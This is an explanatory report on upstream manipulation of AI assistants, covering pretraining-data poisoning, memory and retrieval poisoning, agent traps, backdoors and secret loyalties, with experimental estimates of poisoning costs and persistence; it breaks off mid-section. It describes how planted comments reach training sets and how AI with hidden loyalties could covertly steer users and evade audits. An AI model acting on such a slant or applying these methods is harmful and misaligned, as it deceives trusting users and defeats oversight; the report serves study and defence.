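# Manipulating an AI assistant upstream so that it influences the people who trust it

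## What upstream manipulation of an AI assistant means

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Upstream manipulation means shaping an assistant, or the material it works from, before the conversation in which the assistant influences someone. An adversary can then try to change what people believe or decide without approaching them, through the answers they get from an assistant they trust.

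Suppose a hospital's purchasing manager has to choose between two suppliers of infusion pumps, A and B, and asks an AI assistant whose pumps are safer. The assistant sets out the recalls and warranties of both, and its answer leans towards A. Months earlier, a consultant paid by A had left comments on dozens of trade websites, praising the safety of A's pumps and hinting at problems with B's. Some of those comments ended up in the text a developer used to train the assistant. The manager reads a sober comparison in which every sentence may be true, and she buys from A.

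The consultant is the adversary here, and the manager is the human operator, a term that covers anyone who uses, supervises or approves the work of an assistant. The adversary first shapes the assistant, and the operator later uses it in the ordinary way. The adversary takes no part in that later use. He does not know the manager, see her question or choose when she asks it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes such an adversary as someone who uses a future model as a proxy to reach its users.

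Someone can also manipulate an assistant through its memory instead of its training data. In a hypothetical case from Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026), a chief financial officer clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post. The button's link contains an instruction to favour a certain cloud provider, and the assistant saves that instruction to its memory. Weeks later, the officer asks the assistant to compare vendors. It strongly recommends that provider, and the company commits millions to a contract.

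The taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), would class both cases as integrity violations, in which an attacker makes a system produce output that suits his purposes and can exploit users' trust in it. This report covers a narrower subject because the attack must work through someone's beliefs or decisions. An attacker who hijacks an agent (a language model that can act through tools, such as a browser) and has it wire money to a stranger doesn't need to influence anyone, so that case is outside the scope. It would be within the scope if a clerk had to approve the payment first and the agent's summary misled her. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps* reports a classification of attacks on agents in which the human behind the agent is a separate target. An attacker can reach that person through misleading summaries,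 fatigue from approving repeated requests, or automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine.

### How an assistant comes by what it says

An AI assistant is built around a language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of the network act on one another. An algorithm adjusts these weights while the network works through examples. The model's habits come from those examples, so whoever supplies them can influence how it behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an overview of the science by an international group of experts, divides this process into stages.

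Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Over weeks or months, the network learns to predict what comes next in billions or trillions of examples, mostly text from the web. In doing so, it picks up grammar, facts, and which claims usually go with which names. The resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers turn it into a useful one by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on smaller, chosen datasets. In part of this later training, people compare or rate answers, and an algorithm rewards the model for producing more of the kind they liked. Developers can also train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). This process, called distillation, is an inexpensive way to pass on the teacher's skills, but it may also pass on the teacher's slants.

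The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, though developers collect feedback and fine-tune again, so conversations can become training data. Everything else that affects an answer arrives as input. The system prompt contains instructions that the company behind a product places before each conversation. Retrieval adds documents or web pages to the input during the answer. Persistent memory carries facts and preferences from earlier conversations into later ones. Each tool comes with a description of what it does and when to use it, and returns output, such as a list of prices.

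All of this reaches the model as one stretch of text. As NIST points out, language models have no separate channels for data and instructions, so a web page meant to provide information can also carry a command. In indirect prompt injection, a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads for its user. Agents are more exposed than chatbots because the result of each action becomes input for the next. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) lists memory poisoning and injection through outside content among the known failures that agents make materially worse.

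| Part of the assistant | Who can write to it | How long a change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Anyone who can post where the developer's crawler collects pages: site owners, commenters, editors of online encyclopedias. | In the weights, for the life of the model. Later training may weaken it; removal may require a new model. |
| Fine-tuning examples | Mostly the developer's staff and contractors. Outsiders can reach them where the developer uses public datasets or builds on someone else's model. | In the weights, until further training overrides it or a new model replaces the old one. |
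| Human preference ratings | Raters whom the developer hires, and ordinary users where the developer trains on their feedback. | In the weights. Small shifts can add up from one update to the next. |
| Teacher outputs in distillation | Whoever runs the teacher, and anyone who shaped it earlier. | In the student's weights, even if someone later repairs the teacher. |
| System prompt | The company that runs the product, and anyone who gains access to its settings. | Until someone edits it. Meanwhile it applies to every conversation in that product. |
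| Retrieved pages and documents | Anyone who can publish a page that the search finds, or add a file to the collection it searches. | One conversation, but it recurs for as long as the search keeps finding the page. |
| Persistent memory | The user. Also the author of a link, document or email that gets the assistant to save an entry. | Across conversations, until the user or the provider removes the entry. |
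| Tool descriptions | The supplier of the tool, often a third party. | For as long as the tool stays connected. |
| Tool outputs | Whoever runs the service behind the tool or supplies its data. | One task, unless the agent saves the result. |

Data poisoning means placing material in training data so that the trained model acquires a behaviour the attacker wants. The attacker's share of the training data is the poison rate. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on securing models against tampering, places the main divide between pretraining, which outsiders can try to poison through public websites, and the later stages, where most data is private and an attacker usually needs an insider. As an exception, the report describes how users could coax an assistant into slanted answers and then give those answers a thumbs-up, so that the developer's own feedback system would train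 the model to produce more of them. Outsiders have easy access to pretraining data but lack control over it, since they cannot decide which pages a crawler collects or which of those a filter removes.

Manipulation through retrieval or memory works faster than manipulation through training data. The author of a web page doesn't have to wait for the next training run, and the owner of a "Summarize with AI" button needs only one click from a user. NIST calls the power to alter what a model reads at the time of use "resource control" and distinguishes it from control of the training data and control of the model itself.

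### Dispositions, weights and inputs

The consultant in the hospital case wants to create a disposition, a model's standing tendency to favour certain claims, actors or choices across many conversations. A single wrong answer is less serious. If the assistant gives the wrong year for a recall, the manager can look it up, and the error goes no further. A tendency to prefer A may affect an answer about safety and later the order of a shortlist, even if neither contains a false statement. To detect it, someone would have to ask the same questions many times with the two names swapped and count how often the assistant favours each.

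A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a certain phrase, so a test without the trigger won't reveal it. The most extreme disposition is a secret loyalty, an undisclosed tendency to advance the interests of one actor, called the hidden principal.

Whether the manipulation is in the model's weights or its inputs affects how far it spreads and how hard it is to remove. A change in the weights is present in every copy of the model and potentially in every product that a company builds on it. Nobody can open the file and point to the offending line, and Graf and colleagues warn that repair after poisoned pretraining may mean training again from scratch. A planted input is text that affects only the conversations in which the model reads it, and whoever finds it can delete it.

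To the person asking the question, however, a change to the input can look the same as a change to the weights. The probability of an answer *a* is P(*a* | *q*, *c*, *w*), where *q* is the question, *c* the rest of the input and *w* the weights. An adversary who cannot change *w* can still shift the probabilities by getting the same sentence into *c* every time. A memory entry does this for one user across conversations, and Microsoft explains that the assistant then treats the planted instruction as the user's own preference. A doctored system prompt does it for all users of a product.

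A planted web page slants the assistant's answers for everyone who asks about its subject, as long as the search keeps returning it. That is most likely in a data void, a subject with so few reliable sources that a search returns whatever an interested party has published. The effect resembles that of a slant in the model's weights, but a slant in the weights stays, while users can remove one that comes from memory or retrieval by switching that feature off. A planted page also has to prevail each time over whatever else the model reads.

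Some campaigns may work on both *c* and *w*. Large language model (LLM) grooming is the mass publication of text online to change what language models say, and researchers have accused the pro-Russian Pravda network of websites of doing this. The same page can appear in search results and later in a training set.

### Where the subject ends

In upstream manipulation, the user is the target and asks nothing improper, whereas a user who jailbreaks a model is the attacker and words requests to get around its developer's restrictions. NIST therefore classifies jailbreaking among attacks in which the attacker is the system's primary user.

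Upstream manipulation exploits people's trust in an AI assistant, so using AI to influence people does not always qualify. When a propagandist has a model write a thousand social media posts, the model does what its user wants, and readers come across the posts without consulting an assistant. His work becomes upstream manipulation when he writes for crawlers and search tools, hoping that an assistant will repeat his claims.

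Many researchers worry that a model could develop unintended aims in training and manipulate people to pursue them. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* distinguishes secret loyalties, which someone inserts on purpose, from the other hidden motives it considers, which arise by accident. A planted loyalty therefore has a beneficiary, and the position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* regards this as a starting point for defenders. The two problems can overlap, since a model that helps train its successor might plant its own aims in it. Banerjee and Aarne therefore list misaligned AI agents among the possible attackers.

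It can be hard to tell from an assistant's answers alone where a slant came from. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026), a study of how models discuss their own makers, allows for three origins: the developer wanted the slant, the developer's choices produced it unintentionally, or it emerged as a form of misalignment. Because the same answers would fit any of these, showing that somebody planted a slant takes further evidence, such as the planted text or a record of who put it there.

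Makers may also declare a slant openly, for instance in a model spec, a published document that sets out how a model should behave. The position paper on secret loyalties suggests that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with overt loyalties. A customer who knows that an assistant favours its maker's products can discount the advice or go elsewhere. OpenAI's Model Spec, which Finke and Casper quote, by contrast forbids the assistant from steering users to pursue its own agenda and counts selective emphasis as steering, so a hidden slant in OpenAI's models would break a public commitment.

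Undisclosed sponsored recommendations are a borderline case. A travel assistant might list certain hotels first because they pay its maker a commission. No outsider has tampered with the assistant, it works as its maker designed it, and the hotels may be perfectly good. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on disclosure. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* says a model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and does not disclose this, during regular operations, to operators, auditors, users or other affected parties. The arrangement is therefore advertising if each paying hotel is labeled "sponsored", but without the label the hotels are hidden principals and the maker is the adversary.

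Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* approaches the same case through the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, and calls for software agents that resist hidden kickbacks. Microsoft applies a similar standard to companies, however respectable, that slip promotional instructions into an assistant's memory. It compares the technique to adware because it works without the user's clear awareness or informed consent. Formal disclosure in a sentence deep in the terms of service is harder to classify. A traveller who asks for a quiet hotel near the station learns nothing from it, and it would probably not be enough under a test based on regular operations.

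## Theoretical work: who would do this, how, and why it might fail

A secret loyalty has to be deliberate, undisclosed and in the service of a specific actor. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* gives examples that fail one of these tests. An extremist might deliberately poison pretraining data to insert an ideology, but the resulting model would serve no specific actor. A badly designed reward could accidentally make a model loyal to its developer's chief executive. The extremist's poisoning would still be upstream manipulation if the ideology reached people through an assistant's answers.

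*A research agenda for secret loyalties* classifies loyalties along two axes. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects the model's behavior. At the extremes, the model may act only on a trigger the attacker chose, or it may look for an opportunity in every conversation. Action breadth is the range of things the model might do, from a single action fixed in advance to whatever it judges useful to the principal.

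In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models near the narrow end of both axes. The models encourage a user's extreme plans only if the plans would help one particular politician. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes a hypothetical model at the opposite end of both axes. It works all the time, without any password, to advance one person's interests and to pass the same loyalty on to other powerful AI systems. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that current models have the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for this. The slant in the hospital case is much closer to Lamerton and Roger's models, since all it does is favour supplier A when someone asks about infusion pumps.

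In an ordinary backdoor, the attacker specifies the model's behaviour. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that with a broad loyalty, which is further out on the action axis, he specifies only a goal. The model must then work out who the principal is, what he wants, whether this is a good moment to act and whether anyone would notice. Teaching that probably takes more poisoned data, and the essay describes a large gap between a model that names the United Kingdom as its favourite country and one that plots on the country's behalf. An attacker who only wants to influence opinion may not need to cross that gap, because a consistent preference for one supplier or government is enough to tilt the model's advice.

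*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites two pieces of evidence that the danger is real. Researchers have trained loyalties into models whose weights anyone can download, and one deployed model consulted a particular person's views before answering some political questions. Neither shows that an attacker could secretly do the same to a leading company's assistant. The agenda includes the feasibility of attacks among its five research directions, so its proponents treat that question as open.

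### Bias, backdoors and loyalties

In their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Banerjee and Aarne sort attacks by what the attacker plants. Sabotage makes a model worse at its work, while subversion makes it work for the attacker. There are three types of subversion. A model with a systematic bias leans the same way everywhere, for example towards the Chinese Communist Party. A model with a backdoor misbehaves when it encounters a trigger. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty schemes for its principal without needing a trigger.

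This division and the research agenda would classify some models differently. If agents of the Chinese Communist Party planted a pro-party slant in a model and nobody disclosed it, the slant would be a secret loyalty under the agenda's definition, which doesn't require the model to be cunning. Banerjee and Aarne would call it a systematic bias. They concede that the boundary depends more on the model than on the attack, because the same poisoned data might produce a simple bias today and scheming in a more capable model later.

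They consider systematic bias the least worrying type because it is the easiest to detect. It appears without a trigger, so an evaluator can find it by repeatedly asking the model about politically sensitive topics. Removing it is harder because developers can seldom trace a bias to particular training examples among trillions of words, and later training may suppress its obvious forms while subtler ones persist. People also disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

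The claim that broad bias is easy to detect holds only for subjects that someone thinks to test. Governments and AI companies have built tests for political bias, but a slant towards one maker of infusion pumps could be just as consistent and go unnoticed because nobody has a reason to test for it. The least sophisticated type of subversion may therefore matter more for influencing ordinary decisions than its place at the bottom of the ranking suggests.

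### Traps for agents

The frameworks above deal with changes to a model's weights, while *AI Agent Traps* (2026), by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, deals with its inputs. It defines a trap as content in a web page or other digital resource that someone has designed to misdirect or exploit an AI agent, and distinguishes six classes of trap by the part of the agent's work they target.

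| Class of trap | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Instructions in a page's code that human visitors never see. |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | A product page full of confident, objective-sounding praise that tilts the agent's summary. |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False statements in a document collection that the agent searches. |
| Behavioural control | Action | A command to send the user's private data to the attacker. |
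| Systemic | Many agents at once | A fabricated financial report that sets off a wave of automated selling. |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | A harmless-looking technical summary that a non-expert would approve. |

Cognitive state traps can last longer than a single visit to a page. In the simplest kind, an attacker plants false statements in material the agent can retrieve, either by publishing them where web scrapers will collect them or by uploading a file to a company wiki that the agent indexes automatically. The agent later finds the statements and treats them as fact. In experiments that Franklin and colleagues cite, a handful of carefully written documents in a large collection was enough to control the answers to chosen questions.

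Another kind, latent memory poisoning, plants entries in the agent's memory. Each looks innocent when the agent saves it and does harm only when the agent retrieves it in a particular later conversation. The attacker may not need access to the memory, since one cited experiment planted records through a series of ordinary-looking interactions. Contextual learning traps exploit a model's ability to pick up patterns from its input without any change to its weights. The attacker corrupts the worked examples or feedback the model receives for a task, and the model follows the corrupted pattern. These traps may end with the task, whereas poisoned documents and memories can affect many sessions, and poisoned documents in a shared collection can affect many users.

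Human-in-the-loop traps use the agent to attack the person who supervises it. The attacker might have the agent cause approval fatigue, present risky work in a technical summary that looks routine, or place a malicious link in its answer. These traps exploit automation bias, which leads people to follow a machine's wrong advice and to fail to act when it gives no warning.

The evidence for this class is thin. Franklin and colleagues cite an incident report about invisible text that made AI summarisers repeat ransomware commands as if they were repair instructions. They also cite other researchers' argument that injected instructions could make agents insert phishing links. They name mechanisms for each of the other five classes but none for this one, and they call attacks on the overseer largely unexplored.

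Press coverage can give a stronger impression than the paper does. The Decoder quotes Franklin writing on X that "every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks". The paper is a classification and reports no experiments of its own. It relies on other people's experiments for evidence and describes systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as "a more theoretical attack surface". A later benchmark, *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), added new test categories for four of the classes and placed content injection and human-in-the-loop traps in existing ones.

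### Who would try it

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers on a model's integrity. States have money, skilled staff and a record of sabotaging industrial systems, and the main restraint on them is the diplomatic damage they would suffer if caught. Banerjee and Aarne rank insiders and terrorist groups next, though they expect terrorists to manage little beyond crude poisoning of public datasets. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* ranks the leaders of AI companies alongside states. Senior executives can reach the training infrastructure, bypass monitoring and give plausible reasons for unusual access.

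Banerjee and Aarne leave out profit-seeking criminals, because tampering with a frontier model is difficult and pays badly compared with ransomware. They consider one exception, a trader who plants optimism about certain shares in models that investment funds consult, and buys the shares before the slanted advice spreads through the market. They judge the scheme impractical, partly because the trader could not predict how far the models would sway actual trades. Franklin and colleagues, however, expect commercial actors to use traps for covert product endorsements.

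The two views are compatible because the methods differ in cost. Corrupting a leading model from the inside may require a spy or a bribed engineer. Publishing a web page, or a link that writes to an assistant's memory, costs so little that a pump supplier could recover the expense with one extra order. Commercial manipulation is therefore more plausible through inputs and public web text than through a company's private training data.

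### The argument for working through an assistant

An adversary who wants to change people's minds can also buy advertisements or run fake accounts. The argument that manipulating an assistant would work better has four premises.

The first premise is that people trust assistants. Readers can discount an advertisement because they know who paid for it, but an assistant appears to be working for them. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. That figure measures use rather than trust, since someone may use an assistant every day and still check everything it writes. Experiments with people are needed to determine how far they defer to a slanted answer.

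The second advantage is scale. Banerjee and Aarne open with a fictional operation in which Chinese intelligence officers, who used to break into one codebase at a time, compromise a single coding agent that writes software for much of the American economy. Slanted advice could spread in the same way, since one model could advise all the officials a lobbyist would have to meet one by one. The number of users can be counted, but it overstates the reach of most slants, because an assistant may have hundreds of millions of users of whom only a few thousand ever ask about, for example, infusion pumps.

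The influence may also be hard to trace to its source. Poisoned training examples leave no obvious mark on the finished model, and Franklin and colleagues point out that a trap may take effect long after the agent encountered it. This premise is empirical too, and its strength depends on how the assistant was manipulated. A user can open an assistant's memory and read a planted entry. For retrieval, Franklin and colleagues cite a tool that traces a poisoned answer back to the responsible documents. No comparable method traces a slant in the weights back to the training data that caused it, such as comments on a trade website.

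Finally, unlike a leaflet, an assistant can tailor its influence to each person. An assistant with a slant towards supplier A can talk about alarms to a manager who worries about them and about warranties to one with a tight budget, simply because it adapts every answer to the question. A model with a broad loyalty could go further and choose the argument most likely to work. Experiments would again be needed to find out whether tailored arguments persuade people better. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* counts superhuman persuasion among the capabilities that could make a secret loyalty catastrophic, but calls it speculative.

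### Why it might fail

The attacker has little control over the result. Banerjee and Aarne compare poisoning pretraining data to "spray and pray", since the attacker controls neither which texts are used nor how they affect the model. They think it is unclear whether this method could produce a sophisticated loyalty. The model may also generalise wrongly from its training. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes a hypothetical attacker who trains a model to nudge conversations about Korea and sanctions towards North Korea's view. The model ends up praising authoritarian governments in general, which reveals the manipulation. The essay adds that trained loyalties have so far mostly behaved as intended. However, in the experiments it relies on, researchers chose the fine-tuning data themselves, so the results are weak evidence of what an outsider could achieve by posting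 comments that might end up in the training data.

Later training may weaken whatever he achieves. The same essay describes a year-long training run in which an attacker plants a loyalty in the ninth month and the developer's ordinary training removes it in the last three. He could teach the model to resist such changes, though that makes his task harder. He could also act at the very end, but companies keep updating their models after release. Text planted for pretraining has to survive all the stages that follow. How much of a leaning survives is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a backdoor, which ordinary training examples never activate, and a slant that shows up in everyday answers.

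Companies also replace their models often. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a plot to seize power would almost always need the loyalty to spread to later models, because the model compromised today will probably be out of use by the time the stakes are highest. This is less of a problem for a propagandist, because his text stays on the web, where crawlers can collect it again for the next model. If he wants to influence an election next spring, he only needs to manipulate this year's model.

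Observers also have many chances to notice a consistent slant. Suppose a neutral assistant would favour A and B equally often, and a manipulated one favours A 55% of the time. An auditor would need about 800 independent answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Someone who already suspects a problem could collect that many easily, but a purchasing manager sees only one answer. The auditor must also know what a neutral assistant would recommend, because an honest assistant would favour A too if A's pumps really are somewhat safer.

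Experts disagree about how well audits work. Forethought wrote in January 2026 that auditors could probably catch a secret loyalty in the systems of that time just by questioning the model. FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an exercise in which researchers planted a hidden goal and only auditors with access to the weights and training data found it. The Center for AI Safety holds that attackers may have significant advantages and that developers have great difficulty detecting poisoned documents. These experts disagree partly because they have different kinds of loyalty in mind. A loyalty that is always active gives an auditor more to find than one that becomes active only in a rare situation. Lamerton and Roger report that detection improved but remained low once auditors knew the principal.

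Knowing whom to suspect would therefore help, and *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are only about 25 high-priority principals, mostly senior officials and company leaders, or up to 2,000 people if every insider with access to training systems is included. It also proposes checking models from different companies against each other, since one attacker is unlikely to have penetrated them all. Both ideas suit a conspiracy to seize power better than commercial or political persuasion. Any company with a product to sell could be the hidden principal behind a slanted recommendation. Several developers may also have trained on the same poisoned web pages, in which case their models would share the same slant and comparing them would not expose it.

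### From planted text to a changed decision

These premises and objections bear on different links of one chain. The planted material has to reach the model, the leaning it creates has to survive, the leaning has to surface in a relevant conversation, and the answer has to move the person. Let *R*, *S* and *F* stand for the first three events, and let *d* be the effect size: the average change, when the leaning surfaces, in the probability that the person makes the choice the adversary wants. The expected change per relevant conversation is then

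*E* = P(*R*) × P(*S* | *R*) × P(*F* | *R*, *S*) × *d*

Each probability is conditional on the earlier links having held. Filters lower P(*R*), while later training, model replacement and successful audits lower P(*S* | *R*). Trust and personal fit affect *d*, which could be negative if a clumsy slant puts people off. Multiplying *E* by the number of relevant conversations accounts for scale. The formula also works for planted inputs, where survival means that a page keeps its place in search results or an entry stays in memory.

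The following numbers for the hospital case are invented. The consultant's comments have a 50% chance of entering the assistant's training data. If they do, the preference for A has a 40% chance of surviving until release. A surviving preference appears in 30% of conversations about infusion pumps, and in those conversations it makes the manager 10 percentage points more likely to buy from A.

*E* = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.006

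The manipulation raises A's chance of getting an order by 0.6 percentage points in each relevant conversation. If 2,000 managers ask about pumps, A gains 12 orders on average.

Suppose later training is more thorough and the preference has only a 2% chance of surviving. The expected gain falls to 0.6 of an order, and improving the other stages of the campaign would do little to help the consultant. Even if his comments were certain to enter the training data and the preference surfaced in every relevant conversation, *E* would be 1 × 0.02 × 1 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 4 orders, a third of the original figure. Since none of the factors can be larger than 1, a positive effect cannot exceed the smallest of them.

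Actual results would vary widely around the average, because the material enters the model and the leaning survives either for all users or for none. With the original numbers, both happen one time in five, and A then gains about 60 orders; otherwise it gains nothing. An adversary who can tolerate several failed campaigns may accept those odds, and one failed campaign tells an observer little about the next.

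Most experiments test only part of the chain. Researchers who put poisoned examples into a training set themselves set P(*R*) to 1, and those who show volunteers a slanted answer set all three probabilities to 1 and measure only *d*. Multiplying results from separate experiments is safe only if they concern the same leaning. A faint leaning might pass every audit but persuade hardly anyone, while a blatant one that persuades people in a laboratory might be removed before it reaches users.

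## Experiments on pretraining data

Graf and colleagues studied the first two steps in this chain for web comments posted by strangers. They estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training set. They then trained models on such comments to see whether the models learned to prefer one brand, and how much of that preference later training removed. Both parts of the study are simulations, because they posted nothing on live websites.

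### From a web comment to a training set

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, an open training dataset. A planted comment has to pass three stages to get into such a dataset. The page must accept comments, the program that converts the page to plain text must keep the comment, and the page must then pass the developer's filters. As with the links of the longer chain, the three conditional probabilities multiply:

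P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment extracted) × P(page passes filters)

For the first factor, Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 release of Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. For the other two, they took stored copies of pages, replaced the existing comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words, and ran the edited pages through the tools used to build Dolma 3. The text extractor kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Filtering rules, such as those on length and repetition, then passed 28.8% of the pages, a language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the remainder, so 5.5% of the pages passed all three filters.

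0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attempt on a random page therefore has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data. The paper's introduction gives 0.15% instead, an unexplained difference that is too small to matter here. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, so the planted text had little effect on whether a page passed. Rewriting the planted comments over several rounds, based on which ones had passed, didn't significantly improve their pass rate.

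To get *n* comments into the training set, an attacker has to try *n* / 0.0013 pages. For 250 comments, a number from the backdoor work discussed below, that is roughly 190,000 pages. Most of those attempts would fail immediately because the page doesn't accept comments. An attacker who could skip such pages would need to try only about 6,300.

Many comment sections require an account. In the paper's breakdown by platform, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, had forms open to anyone. Counting only those would lower the chance of inclusion to about 0.03% and raise the number of random pages to about 820,000. This correction is rough because the totals in the breakdown don't match the number of pages in the main text. Graf and colleagues also acknowledge that websites may block automated posts in ways that a stored page doesn't reveal, and that the one set of filters they tested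 may differ from those of the large AI companies.

They point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents would be more than all of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. An attacker could reach 0.13% only by commenting on every page in the crawl that accepts comments. The estimate suggests only that a small, targeted campaign is feasible.

Advertisements failed as a way to get text into training data. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements, because the archive stores a page before the advertisements load. When they loaded 10,000 pages in full, most slots filled, but usually with separate frames that the crawler couldn't read. None of the text it could read in the slots came from an advertiser. They left out sponsored articles, which a site publishes as part of its own text, so the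 result doesn't rule out buying influence over training data that way.

### Brand preferences before and after fine-tuning

The training experiment builds on *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), which was the first study to test whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data last after developers turn the model into a chatbot. The researchers trained models of up to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and supplied 0.1% of those tokens themselves. In one attack, which they called belief manipulation, they planted conversations in which an assistant always preferred one product to another or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison. The attack used no trigger, and the slant persisted through two stages of later training. After both, the largest model's reply to a user described Texas as slightly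 smaller than California and gave made-up areas to match.

Zhang and colleagues tested lower poison rates only for a simpler attack, in which a trigger makes the model produce gibberish. They argued that a poison rate of 0.1% was feasible because an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, which at the time made up 4.3% of a common training set. Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 is far smaller, so poisoning through Wikipedia now looks less promising.

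Graf and colleagues used three of the earlier brand pairs: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short exchanges that favoured one brand for reasons such as safety or cost. They kept 20 of these for testing and mixed the other 40 into the pretraining data, repeating them as often as necessary to reach poison rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, then fine-tuned them on ordinary conversations and safety examples that contained no poison.

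To measure preference, they asked the model questions and, for each one, compared the probabilities of two answers that differed only in which brand they praised. The score is the share of questions for which the answer favouring the attacker's brand was more probable. The table shows how many percentage points higher this score was than that of an unpoisoned model of the same size. A base model has been through pretraining only.

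| Weights | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Fine-tuned, 0.001% | Fine-tuned, 0.01% | Fine-tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

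In the largest base model, the preference for the attacker's brand rose by 11 to 19 percentage points. Fine-tuning cut this to 2 or 3 points. The test had 20 questions for each of three brand pairs, so the remaining shift is one or two questions out of 60 and could be noise. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift after fine-tuning, and the largest kept 14%.

The effect on the assistant also depended on how the comments were labelled. The results above come from exchanges labelled "User" and "Assistant", which look odd under a news article and are easy to filter out. When Graf and colleagues removed all labels, the largest base model still shifted by 18 points, but after fine-tuning it scored 0.3 points below the clean model. The unlabelled comments, which looked most like real ones, therefore left no measurable preference in the assistant.

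These results are less alarming than those of Zhang and colleagues, and the amount of poison doesn't explain why. Zhang and colleagues spread about 100 million poisoned tokens over 100 comparisons, while Graf's largest model was trained on about 52 million for a single brand pair. The two teams fine-tuned on different data and trained models of different sizes, and either difference could explain the gap. Companies put their assistants through much more later training than either team did, which probably makes the effects of poisoning even less likely to survive. But all of these models are far smaller than commercial ones, and a trend across five small models is a poor guide to what happens at that scale.

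### What the preference score says about a conversation

A likelihood comparison shows which of two given sentences a model assigns a higher probability, but not what the model would write. An assistant asked whether Boeing or Airbus makes safer aircraft may say that both have good records and that the answer depends on the type of aircraft. The test doesn't measure how likely that reply is, although it is probably the most common one.

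The score also counts reversals but ignores their size. Suppose poisoning changes a model's probabilities for the two answers from 49/51 to 51/49. The test records a complete reversal, but if the model chose between those answers in proportion to their probabilities, only 2 users in 100 would get a different one. The test would record nothing for a change from 10/90 to 40/60, although 30 users in 100 would get a different answer. A 19-point shift in the score therefore doesn't imply a 19-point shift in recommendations, and it is even weaker evidence of how many people would change their minds.

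Someone choosing infusion pumps would also rarely ask directly whether A is better than B. She might ask for a shortlist, or for questions to put to a salesman. A preference that appears when the model has to choose between two ready-made sentences may not affect its answer to either request. The measure is most useful as an early warning, because if training has removed a preference even from this forced choice, the preference is unlikely to be strong in free conversation.

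Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on free text in *State media control influences large language models*, a study of government propaganda. They took Llama 2, a model with 13 billion weights and relatively little Chinese in its training data, and continued its pretraining on news articles scripted by the Chinese state. They then gave it standard fine-tuning in English and asked it about China's leaders and institutions. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the retrained one answered no and referred to a "people's democracy".

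Other Chinese text also made the answers more favourable, but the scripted news had a larger effect, even when the comparison articles came from state-controlled media and covered similar events at similar dates. The effect therefore seems to come partly from the government's own wording. The experiment's conditions also strengthened the effect, because the model was trained on the articles at the end of pretraining, in a language it had barely learned, and its later training was in a different language. A campaign that scatters comments over the English-language web would have none of these advantages.

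### How many documents it takes

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on data to which they had added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which random gibberish followed a trigger phrase.

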